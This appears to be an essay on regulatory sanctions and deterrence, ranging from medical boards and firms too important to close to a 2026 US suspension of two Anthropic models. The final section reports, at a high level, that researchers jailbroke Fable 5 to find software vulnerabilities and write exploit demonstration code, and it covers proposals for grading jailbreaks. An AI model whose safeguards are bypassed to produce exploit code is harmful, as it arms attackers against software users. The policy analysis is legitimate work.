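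Nagin's conclusion, which is often stated too broadly, rests on evidence about the chance of getting caught. That evidence does not show that a mandatory penalty after someone is caught deters anyone, so it supports New Jersey's random audits of lawyers' client accounts but not its old rule of automatic disbarment. Raising the chance of getting caught also costs money; *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* found that boards with more staff disciplined doctors more often.

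It is less clear how well findings about robbery and gun crime apply to doctors. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less, probably because patrols had never prevented much of it. Doctors also have more to lose than most people who commit street crimes, and more time to think about what they could lose, so the severity of a penalty may matter more to them. But the first six months of suspension may frighten a doctor more than the difference between a long suspension and revocation.

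### Evidence on companies

The most thorough review of how companies respond to legal threats is *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014). They found 265 eligible studies and, according to the abstract, summarized 106. Nearly half of the results concerned environmental offenses, and most of the others concerned financial ones.

The studies were too different to combine into one figure, so Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 separate averages. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 25 averages. None of the four was for punishment alone.

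The table compares results for companies, all expressed as a correlation between the legal measure and lower offending. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Type of measure | Results averaged | Average correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, such as fines or prosecution | 10 | 0.083 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | No |
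| Several types together | 6 | 0.114 | Yes |

Simpson and colleagues emphasize that only mixed measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. That effect is small, with a correlation of 0.114 that accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. It is also barely larger than the effect of punishment alone, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. The review therefore provides weak evidence that mixed measures work better than punishment alone, and no evidence that punishment fails.

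The result for inspections is also hard to interpret because a second set of eight results, which compared groups of companies, showed a large deterrent effect. The two may conflict because regulators inspect the worst companies most often, which would make inspections look harmful in a simple correlation. Studies with weaker designs also tended to find stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

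A later analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 results from 58 studies. Mixed measures again had a consistent effect. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and only in some types of study. The paper recommends regular inspections combined with education or cooperation. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the analysis as long overdue but noted that the available studies were limited for most of its tests.

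Most of this research concerns penalties much smaller than the loss of a frontier developer's right to operate. If a license were worth $300 billion to a developer, a 1% chance of losing it would outweigh any gain below $3 billion. But the threat would deter the developer only if it believed the regulator would revoke the license, and if the people making the decisions bore enough of the loss. A manager who skips a safety test to release a model early may get a bonus and risk only a job, while the shareholders would bear the loss of the license.

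### Direct tests in medicine

The best test would be to find a medical board that suddenly became stricter and check whether complaints, malpractice or injuries to patients then fell. No published study appears to have done this. A good test for lawyers would be to compare thefts from client accounts in New Jersey before and after its 1979 disbarment rule. Comparing disciplinary rates between states can't replace such tests, because a low rate could mean either that a board is lenient or that fear of discipline has made its doctors behave well.

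The closest studies are of exclusion from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and from other public programs. Excluded doctors keep their licenses, but most lose a large share of their patients. Medical Xpress' *Exclusion of doctors from public health insurance up 2007 to 2017* (2018) reports that the government excluded only 2,222 doctors in that period, or 0.29% of doctors.

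*Physician Health Crime Deterrence* (Chen, Shin and Jena, 2018) examined how the colleagues of excluded doctors billed Medicare. It defined colleagues as doctors in the same area who shared patients with the excluded doctor, and compared them with doctors who shared no patients with anyone excluded. The colleagues' billing rose in the year before the exclusion and fell back toward normal in the year after. The response was larger when the exclusion was harder to predict.

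Chen and colleagues interpret the fall as deterrence, but lost referrals could also explain it. A dishonest doctor may have been referring patients for unnecessary care, and those referrals would have stopped when the government excluded the doctor. *Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes* partly answers this objection. It found that doctors in the same organization who seemed likely to commit fraud began to respond when prosecutors indicted their colleague, before the exclusion. This also fits Nagin's view that getting caught matters more than the penalty.

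A federal investigation of heart implants provides stronger evidence. Medicare does not pay to implant a defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in certain patients within 90 days of a procedure to open a blocked artery or 40 days of a heart attack. Many hospitals implanted defibrillators during these periods anyway and billed Medicare. In 2010 the Department of Justice began requesting patient records, and it eventually settled with nearly 500 hospitals for $280 million.

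Howard and McCarthy (2020), in *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care*, used data on every Florida hospital that served the general public. They estimated that the investigation reduced implants that Medicare did not cover by 22%, which would save $2.7 billion nationally over ten years. They had no unaffected hospitals to use as a control group, so they compared these implants with ones that Medicare did cover.

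The average settlement was less than $1 million per hospital, which is small for a hospital and a much lighter penalty than losing a license. The investigation probably worked because the government was reading the records of the patients in question. Some doctors waited until the 90 days had passed. Among patients who had had an artery opened, implants within 90 days fell from about 680 a year to 280, while implants in the following 90 days rose from about 180 to 240.

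Studies of opioid enforcement find large effects but cannot separate deterrence from incapacitation. Adam Soliman, interviewed in the American Economic Association's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), found that federal action against a single doctor reduced a county's opioid supply by about 10%. About 1% of opioid prescribers accounted for nearly half of all doses, so stopping one of them could cause much of that fall even if no other doctor prescribed less. The decline grew over time, which suggests that some other doctors did prescribe less. A University of Virginia paper by Mathur found that arrests of doctors reduced opioid prescribing by about 20%, but that arrests after 2010 had no effect on average.

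### Concealment, caution and silence

Harsher sanctions give people a stronger reason to behave well, but they can also lead people to hide their mistakes. Suppose Hayes has made a serious error, and losing her license would cost her $3 million. If she reports the error, she has a 10% chance of losing her license, for an expected loss of $300,000. If she falsifies the patient's record, the chance falls to 4% and the expected loss to $120,000, so hiding the error is worth $180,000 to her. If the worst sanction were instead a suspension that cost her $300,000, with the same probabilities, hiding the error would be worth only $18,000.

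Some evidence suggests that fear causes concealment. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* surveyed 232 nurses who had failed to report their own contact with patients' blood or other fluids. About 45% strongly agreed that they had feared blame, and 59% thought an explicit no-blame policy would help. But when the nurses had to pick one main reason, slightly more chose the long or complicated reporting process than chose blame. Simplifying that process might help about as much as a milder penalty. These nurses were mostly hiding a risk to themselves, whereas a doctor who has harmed a patient has more to fear.

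Colleagues may stay silent too. In interviews for *Fitness-to-practice concerns in rural undergraduate medical education*, an Australian study, one staff member complained that reporting a colleague was "all or nothing", with no accepted steps in between. This is another argument for probation.

A much larger survey suggests that doctors more often fail to report a colleague because they expect nothing to happen than because they expect the punishment to be excessive. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 US doctors in 2009 for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*. Of the 309 who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague, 67% had reported the most recent one. When asked why they had ever failed to report someone, 15% said nothing would happen, 12% feared retribution, and 9% said the colleague would be punished excessively. The survey probably underestimates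 how many doctors stayed silent, since they had to admit to it, but it gives little reason to think that tougher sanctions would stop most reports. Protecting people who report, and telling them what happened afterwards, would probably encourage more reporting than reducing the penalty would.

Honest doctors may also become too cautious. KevinMD's *How punitive board tactics are harming pain management physicians* (2026) argues that boards accuse pain specialists first and look for proof later, and that this has a chilling effect. The article is advocacy by people who reviewed the literature, and complaints about unfair procedure do not show how many patients went without treatment. The concern is still reasonable. When one hospital reviewed its own disputed defibrillator implants, it found no justification for 15% of them. The others were potentially justifiable or had the wrong diagnosis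 on record, so an indiscriminate crackdown could have stopped some useful operations.

Soliman's results show that enforcement can harm patients and still be worthwhile. Heroin deaths rose by about 50% after the crackdowns, probably because some people who could no longer get pills switched to heroin. But there were two fewer deaths from prescription opioids for each additional heroin death. This supports acting against the worst prescribers while expanding treatment for their patients.

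The case for tougher sanctions is strongest for deliberate and repeated misconduct, where six revocations in more than 100 cases seems very few, and weakest for mistakes that a regulator would not discover unless someone reported them. A board can treat the two differently. If it promised Hayes nothing worse than the $300,000 suspension for an error she reported, a 10% chance of that sanction would cost her $30,000 on average, while hiding the error would still cost her $120,000. An AI developer whose staff discover a dangerous failure during testing has a similar choice, and it will be more likely to report the failure if it cannot lose its license for doing so.

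## Companies too important to close

A company that runs AI models inside hospitals and banks, or supplies electricity to half a state, is much harder to replace than Carol Hayes. Its managers know this, so they may doubt that a regulator would ever take away its license.

### What changes when the holder is a firm

Hayes's skill belongs to her, so banning her from practicing stops anyone from using it. A company's abilities lie in its staff, equipment and records, all of which can move to another company that has a license. A frontier developer that lost its license could sell its models and computers to a competitor, and most of its researchers would probably find new jobs within weeks. This might suit a regulator if the problem was bad management, but it wouldn't help if the model itself was dangerous, because the sale would only change who owned it.

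Closing a company also hurts many people who did nothing wrong. Employees who knew nothing about the misconduct lose their jobs, and customers lose a service their own businesses may depend on.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Hayes wrote her own prescriptions, but in a company one person may set a target, another may break the rules to meet it, and the shareholders may pay the fine. The bank Wells Fargo paid more than $5 billion in penalties and compensation after its employees opened accounts without customers' permission to meet quotas set by management. A federal regulator settled its cases against three former executives for $150,000 in total, less than 1% of what it had sought, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

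### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with 85,000 employees. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and Andersen staff shredded documents about the case. On June 15, 2002, a Houston jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice. The same day, the SEC (2002), which regulates US securities markets, announced that Andersen would stop practicing before it by August 31. Andersen had little choice, because the conviction was grounds for automatic suspension (Accountancy Age, *Andersen to cease audits by August*, 2002). It also gave up its licenses in all 50 states.

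By the end of August, Andersen had fewer than 3,000 of its 26,000 US employees left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*. Competitors had been hiring its teams since prosecutors indicted it in March, and much of its staff had left before it lost its licenses. Deloitte & Touche took 2,000 people in one deal. Many clients wanted to keep the same auditors because changing firms could double the cost of the first year's audit. The sanction closed the firm, but many of its people went on doing the same work at other firms.

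The transition was fairly smooth for clients, but it left the industry more concentrated. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study for Congress, found that the four remaining large firms audited companies that made 99% of public-company sales. Conflicts of interest and the need for industry expertise often left a large company with three or fewer real options. GAO found no evidence yet that competition had suffered, but it didn't expect smaller firms to grow enough to take the lost firm's place.

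In May 2005, the Supreme Court reversed Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005). By then Andersen had no audit business left, so it could not resume work as a wrongly suspended doctor can.

That August, prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement with KPMG, one of the four survivors. KPMG had admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that cost the government at least $2.5 billion. A deferred prosecution agreement resembles a stayed sanction, because prosecutors file a charge and drop it if the company keeps to set terms. Under the terms listed in the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), KPMG paid the $456 million, closed two parts of its tax practice and accepted a corporate monitor for three years. The government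 appointed a former SEC chairman as the monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is keeping to the agreement. Prosecutors also charged nine individuals. The attorney general said the deal protected "innocent workers and others from the consequences of a conviction".

A column republished by CorpWatch, *KPMG Partners Lucked Out*, argued that the government didn't dare charge KPMG because that would have left too few large accounting firms. If so, closing Andersen weakened the threat of charges against every remaining firm.

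Prosecutors may have drawn too broad a lesson from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This supports prosecuting ordinary companies more often, but it is less reassuring about licensed ones. Andersen was a partnership, so it was not in the sample, and most companies do not need a license that they would lose if convicted. Prosecutors may also have offered agreements to the companies they thought a conviction would destroy, so those that were convicted may have been more likely to survive.

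### Why only the smaller threat works

A small game with invented numbers can illustrate the problem. A regulator announces what it will do if an AI developer skips its safety tests. The developer then decides whether to skip them. If it does and the regulator finds out, the regulator decides whether to carry out its threat.

By then, the untested model has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an expected harm of $5 billion. Closing the company would prevent all of that harm but cost customers and employees $8 billion in disruption. Freezing new releases would prevent $3 billion of the expected harm and cost $1 billion.

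| Regulator's choice | Expected harm averted | Disruption | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Freeze new releases | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Close the company | $5 billion | $8 billion | −$3 billion |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A regulator that cares about the public will freeze releases rather than close the company, because closing it would be worse than doing nothing. The developer can work this out before it decides about the tests.

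Suppose skipping the tests would earn the developer an extra $1 billion, and it has a 50% chance of getting caught. Closure would cost it $300 billion. If it believed the regulator would close it, its expected loss would be $150 billion, and it would run the tests. But it doesn't believe this, so it expects to lose nothing and skips them. A freeze on releases would cost it only $4 billion, but it believes the regulator would impose one, so its expected loss is $2 billion, which exceeds the gain. A law that let the regulator only freeze releases would therefore deter this developer more than a law that let it only close companies.

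The threat of closure becomes believable if the danger is great enough. If a freeze always averts 60% of the harm, closure is the better choice once the expected harm exceeds $17.5 billion. That equals a 35% chance of the $50 billion disaster, or a 1.75% chance of a $1 trillion one. A regulator might well accept the 1.75% estimate for a very capable model, but nobody can measure such a small probability reliably, and the developer's experts would argue that it was lower.

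The developer can also influence the cost of disruption. If closing it would cost the public only $2 billion, closure would bring a net benefit of $3 billion, more than the freeze, and the developer would have to take the threat seriously. California could suspend Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023 partly because few people depended on them. Every hospital or government agency that comes to rely on a developer brings it revenue and makes closure less likely. This happens even if the managers don't intend it, and they have no reason to prevent it.

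The same tactic could defeat the freeze. If a developer delivered its security fixes only as part of new models, a freeze would leave its customers exposed to hackers. Once the disruption cost more than $3 billion, the regulator would do nothing. A regulator should therefore exempt security fixes from any freeze and require important customers to have a backup supplier ready. Both measures would make the regulator's threats more credible without harsher penalties.

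A regulator might still close a company it would otherwise keep open, to deter the others. This makes more sense for Ohio, which has thousands of doctors to deter, than for an AI regulator with only a handful of companies. A legislature could instead make closure automatic after certain failures, as the SEC's rules did after a conviction. But the legislature could later grant an exemption, and a company that employed many voters would expect one. The game probably overstates the chance of closure, because officials would get blamed for a visible disruption and get little credit for preventing a disaster.

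### The enforcement pyramid

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an alternative to all-or-nothing threats in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator uses most, is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the license and, at the tip, revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does.

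Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many companies obey the law because they want to do right or protect their reputation, and that treating them as criminals from the start would waste their goodwill. Other companies obey because they know that penalties can escalate. On this view, a regulator that can impose a severe sanction as a last resort seldom needs to use it and can do most of its work by persuasion.

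In the game above, the pyramid lacks a credible top penalty, since nobody expects the regulator to close the company. The pyramid can still work with the freeze as its top penalty, but only up to a limit. With a 50% chance of getting caught, a freeze that costs the developer $4 billion deters any violation worth less than $2 billion to it. If releasing a model early were worth $3 billion, the developer would do it anyway. The regulator could respond with a longer freeze, which stays credible as long as it prevents more harm than it causes.

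A regulator that escalates step by step also learns about the company. If the developer ignores the freeze, the freeze averts nothing, and the regulator has to choose between closure and doing nothing. Closure then becomes worthwhile at a 16% chance of the $50 billion disaster instead of 35%. A regulator that began with an estimate of 10% might reasonably raise it to 20% after a company defied a direct order, which would give closure a net benefit of $2 billion. The pyramid can therefore make the threat of closure credible against open defiance, which is enough to make companies obey the freeze. It does not help against a company that cooperates just enough to keep the regulator's estimate low.

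It also gives a company several chances. That is sensible when early failures are small, as most bad prescriptions are, but an AI developer's first serious failure might be the disaster the regulator wanted to prevent. For the most dangerous violations, the regulator should be able to start with the freeze.

Regulators and courts have used similar partial sanctions on large companies, three of which are well documented.

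### Wells Fargo's asset cap

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Wells Fargo could keep taking deposits and making loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year.

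Under published conditions, the bank could not grow again until it had written plans for better governance and risk management, gotten the Fed to accept them, put them into practice, and completed an independent review of the results.

The cap hurt the bank much more than its customers. In the second quarter of 2020, the bank's net interest income, its largest source of revenue, fell by 18%. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports that its chief financial officer estimated the damage might have been half as large without the cap. But the pandemic made the cap more harmful to the public, because small businesses needed emergency loans. The Federal Reserve (2020) stopped counting those loans toward the cap and required the bank to give its benefits from them to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits. This was a good solution because it helped the borrowers without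 rewarding the bank for being useful in a crisis.

In 2018, Wells Fargo's chief executive expected the cap on the bank's assets to last until early 2019, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* It lasted until May 30, 2025, when the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* took effect. The rest of the 2018 order ended in March 2026, after a second outside review.

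The bank continued to have compliance problems under the cap. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion in penalties and compensation for conduct that included charging illegal fees and wrongly repossessing cars. Some of this conduct had continued into 2022, four years after the cap began. The bureau's director said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the Wells Fargo Law Enforcement Action* that efforts to increase profits had delayed reform and that regulators should consider further limits. In September 2024, another regulator found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering.

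When the cap ended, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters asked the Fed to restore it and break up the bank. They complained in their letter that the Fed had justified its decision in a vague two-page order (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2025). The Fed, which had read the outside reviews and done its own, maintained that the bank had met every condition. The public can't tell who is right because it can't see the detailed examination reports.

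Karen Petrou, a banking analyst, made the opposite criticism of the cap. She argued in Campbell's *Wells shed its asset cap* that if the bank kept failing to comply, its supervisors should have increased the penalty to force faster action. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would also have called for a heavier penalty, but the Fed kept the same one in place for seven years.

### Boeing's production and certificates

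Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a unit inside Boeing to issue these certificates on its behalf. The agency withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality, according to the FAA (2026).

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA had been issuing the certificates for that model itself for more than four years, so taking the job away from Boeing had not been enough to catch the fault. By the final inspection, other parts may already cover a mistake. The agency then limited Boeing to 38 of these aircraft a month, which put pressure on production rather than on the final paperwork.

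The FAA relaxed the limits in steps. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue some certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). In October it raised the monthly limit to 42 planes after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA found that production quality was similar in the weeks Boeing issued certificates and the weeks the agency did, and on July 20, 2026, it returned the power to issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates to Boeing. FAA inspectors continue to audit the factories.

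Having Boeing's unit and the FAA's inspectors alternate weeks was a clever way to decide whether to trust Boeing again, because the FAA could compare their findings directly. The comparison would reveal whether Boeing's unit overlooked faults that the agency's inspectors usually found, but not faults that both missed. The FAA announced the result without publishing the figures.

It is also unclear how much the production limit cost Boeing. FlightGlobal (2025) counted first flights of new aircraft and estimated that Boeing was completing roughly 32 of these jets a month in 2025, fewer than the limit allowed. Engines and some other parts were scarce, so for much of that year Boeing might have built about as many aircraft without the limit.

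### PG&E on probation

PG&E supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010, a jury convicted the company of felonies, and a federal court put it on probation for five years from January 2017. A company on probation stays in business while a judge sets conditions and can appoint a monitor to report on it.

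The judge, William Alsup, wrote "I must acknowledge failure" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022). While on probation, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people and burned 23,956 structures. It pleaded guilty to 84 charges of manslaughter over one of the fires.

Most of the fires began when trees fell on power lines. PG&E had neglected tree clearance for decades and left most of the work to contractors, whom it blamed when they missed a dangerous tree. Alsup eventually required the company to hire and train at least 30 inspectors of its own, and regretted not requiring more.

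In January 2019 Alsup proposed that PG&E turn off its riskiest lines before windstorms. The company objected, and he urged the measure without ordering it. PG&E then adopted it, and its local distribution lines caused no fires in that year's windstorms. Customers complained about the power cuts, so the company kept more lines on. In 2020, a tree hit a live line in a windstorm and started a fire that killed four people. In July 2021, PG&E left another line on for hours after an unexplained fault, although the only customer still receiving power was a railroad with batteries. The resulting fire was the second largest in California's history.

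Probation may still have had some effect despite these deaths. The power cuts very probably prevented some fires, and drought made others worse. But Alsup had little to threaten PG&E with. Doctors on probation in California know that the medical board can revoke their licenses, whereas nobody could cut off electricity to millions of people to punish PG&E.

PG&E also did not have to reform to get off probation. The closest precedent suggested that a court could not extend the term beyond five years, and prosecutors did not ask for an extension. Probation ended on January 25, 2022. Six days later, a state agency awarded PG&E a safety certificate because it had met the statutory requirements, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022). Alsup thought California might have to break up the company.

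### What the cases have in common

| | Wells Fargo | Boeing | PG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Limit on total assets | Loss of power to certify aircraft; monthly production limit | Criminal probation with a monitor |
| Dates | February 2018 to May 2025 | Certificates: 2019 to July 2026. Limit: from 2024, raised in October 2025 | January 2017 to January 2022 |
| What ended or eased it | Accepted plans, put into practice, and an outside review | FAA inspections and a comparison of alternate weeks | The end of the five-year term |
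| Conduct during the sanction | More violations, then improvement that satisfied the Fed | Door plug failure in 2024, then production quality that satisfied the FAA | At least 31 wildfires |

In all three cases, an authority imposed a real sanction on a company that was too important to close, and the company kept serving its customers. This fits the game's prediction that regulators will carry out the smaller threat. But serious failures continued for years afterwards in each case, so a credible sanction does not necessarily work. The authorities relied on outsiders or their own inspectors to judge progress, rather than on the company's word.

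Sanctions seem likely to work when a company has to meet conditions to have them lifted, as Wells Fargo and Boeing did, and to fail when they simply expire, but three cases are far too few to establish this. If half of all companies in such trouble improved regardless of what anyone did, there would be a 50% chance that at least two out of three would improve.

The companies also faced other pressures. Wells Fargo changed its chief executive and paid billions in penalties, and Boeing had to win back airlines and passengers after two crashes, so either might have reformed without the sanction. The Fed and the FAA judged the success of their own sanctions, while the harshest assessment came from a judge, who had no agency's record to defend. Disasters are also rare. Nearly five years passed between the second 737 MAX crash and the door plug failure, so a few quiet years since then are weak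 evidence that Boeing has changed.

A regulator could learn more by building a comparison into the sanction, as the FAA did, than by studying more famous cases, which people remember because the companies failed spectacularly. Before letting an AI developer approve its own releases again, the regulator could have government testers and the company's testers examine the same models separately for several months, then publish what each group found.

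## AI services that were suspended and restored

In June 2026, the US government stopped two of Anthropic's AI models for 18 days, a much shorter period than the years-long sanctions on Wells Fargo, Boeing and PG&E. This was the closest the United States has come to suspending a frontier developer's license, and nobody had written down in advance how such a suspension should work.

### From release to shutdown

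On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use such models to find and fix software flaws.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with government officials and received their approval to release it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the government reversed its position within three days.

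*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the White House to act. On Thursday, June 11, Jassy told senior officials that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which the industry calls a jailbreak. The researchers had gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amazon had little reason to exaggerate the problem because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing.

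The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a frantic effort by officials to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to the company as saying that officials gave it 90 minutes to take the model down, without any details, and that it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts are consistent with Amodei declining to withdraw a model over a fault he considered minor.

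At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using either model without an export license and threatening criminal penalties. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. This made the order easier for the government to carry out, much as the Federal Reserve could cap Wells Fargo's growth without closing its branches. But the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model.

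### What the government wanted fixed

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different way to end it. One official said on June 12 that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could do little but wait for that. Sacks wrote the next day that the company should fix the jailbreak, which he expected to be easy.

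In his letter, Lutnick instead feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic could not rule that out because it could not check who its users were. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

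Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order before it went out, and said the law did not require them to.

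All these reasons could be true at once. A government can have good grounds for keeping intelligence secret, but a suspended company needs to know what it must fix. When the government lifted the order, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide with a better filter. The filter met Sacks's demand, but it is hard to see how it addressed Lutnick's concern. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly on foreign access.

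### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as simple and already known. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, suspending Fable 5 did not keep that information from attackers.

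Officials described a much worse problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The jailbreak Anthropic described could not have done that, although the officials may have had other reports as well.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. She concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the paper described ordinary defensive work, and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.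 They argued that such models "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

Moussouris's opinion is more persuasive than the number of signatures, because she had seen the evidence and most of the other signatories had not. But she got the paper from Anthropic, and it may not have covered what the other five companies found. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about Amazon's jailbreak.

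That does not settle whether the order was reasonable on June 12. Officials had a warning from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, and Anthropic itself had been saying since April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely. A UK interim orders tribunal might have acted on that, but Ohio's medical board, which needs stronger evidence, probably could not have. Even the UK tribunal would first have had to consider whether conditions were enough. For example, Anthropic could have sent a wider range of security questions to Opus 4.8 while experts examined the report, which is roughly how the eventual fix worked.

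The existence of a jailbreak can't be the test for suspending a model, because every model has some. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed that British government testers had developed a jailbreak for it within hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that requiring perfect resistance to jailbreaks might leave no useful frontier models.

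CNAS, a think tank, wants the government to grade each jailbreak instead. The grade would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it still works during long tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could reproduce it. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed a similar scale that also measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on that measure. The two proposals overlap enough that agreeing on a scale should not be difficult, but agreeing on who does the scoring will be harder because developers have an interest in low scores.

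### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei kept a low profile in the talks to reduce friction, while co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. This was sensible of Anthropic, but a license holder's chances of reinstatement should not depend on which executive the regulator finds easier to deal with.

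On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government therefore restored the model with fewer safeguards first, because it trusted the users. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

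Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic, which the law firm Spencer Fane describes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The same day, Anthropic announced the new filter and a longer list of promises. The table combines both lists.

| Change or commitment | Who can check it | What the public was not told |
|---|---|---|
| A new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Government testers, who tried it before the return | The test results |
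| Detecting and fixing security risks | Mostly Anthropic | What would count as a failure |
| Early government access to important new models and their safeguards | Government testers | How early, and what happens if they object |
| Telling the government about malicious use and serious jailbreaks | The government, where it has other sources | Deadlines, and how serious a case has to be |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | The government | The amounts |
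| Work on standards for later releases | The government and other developers | The standards |

The government testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is independent of Anthropic but part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. According to Anthropic, they tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is puzzling that the department had suspended the model. The department may have acted before CAISI finished testing, which would have been defensible in an emergency if someone had said so. Amazon's report, which would help outsiders judge the matter, remained private.

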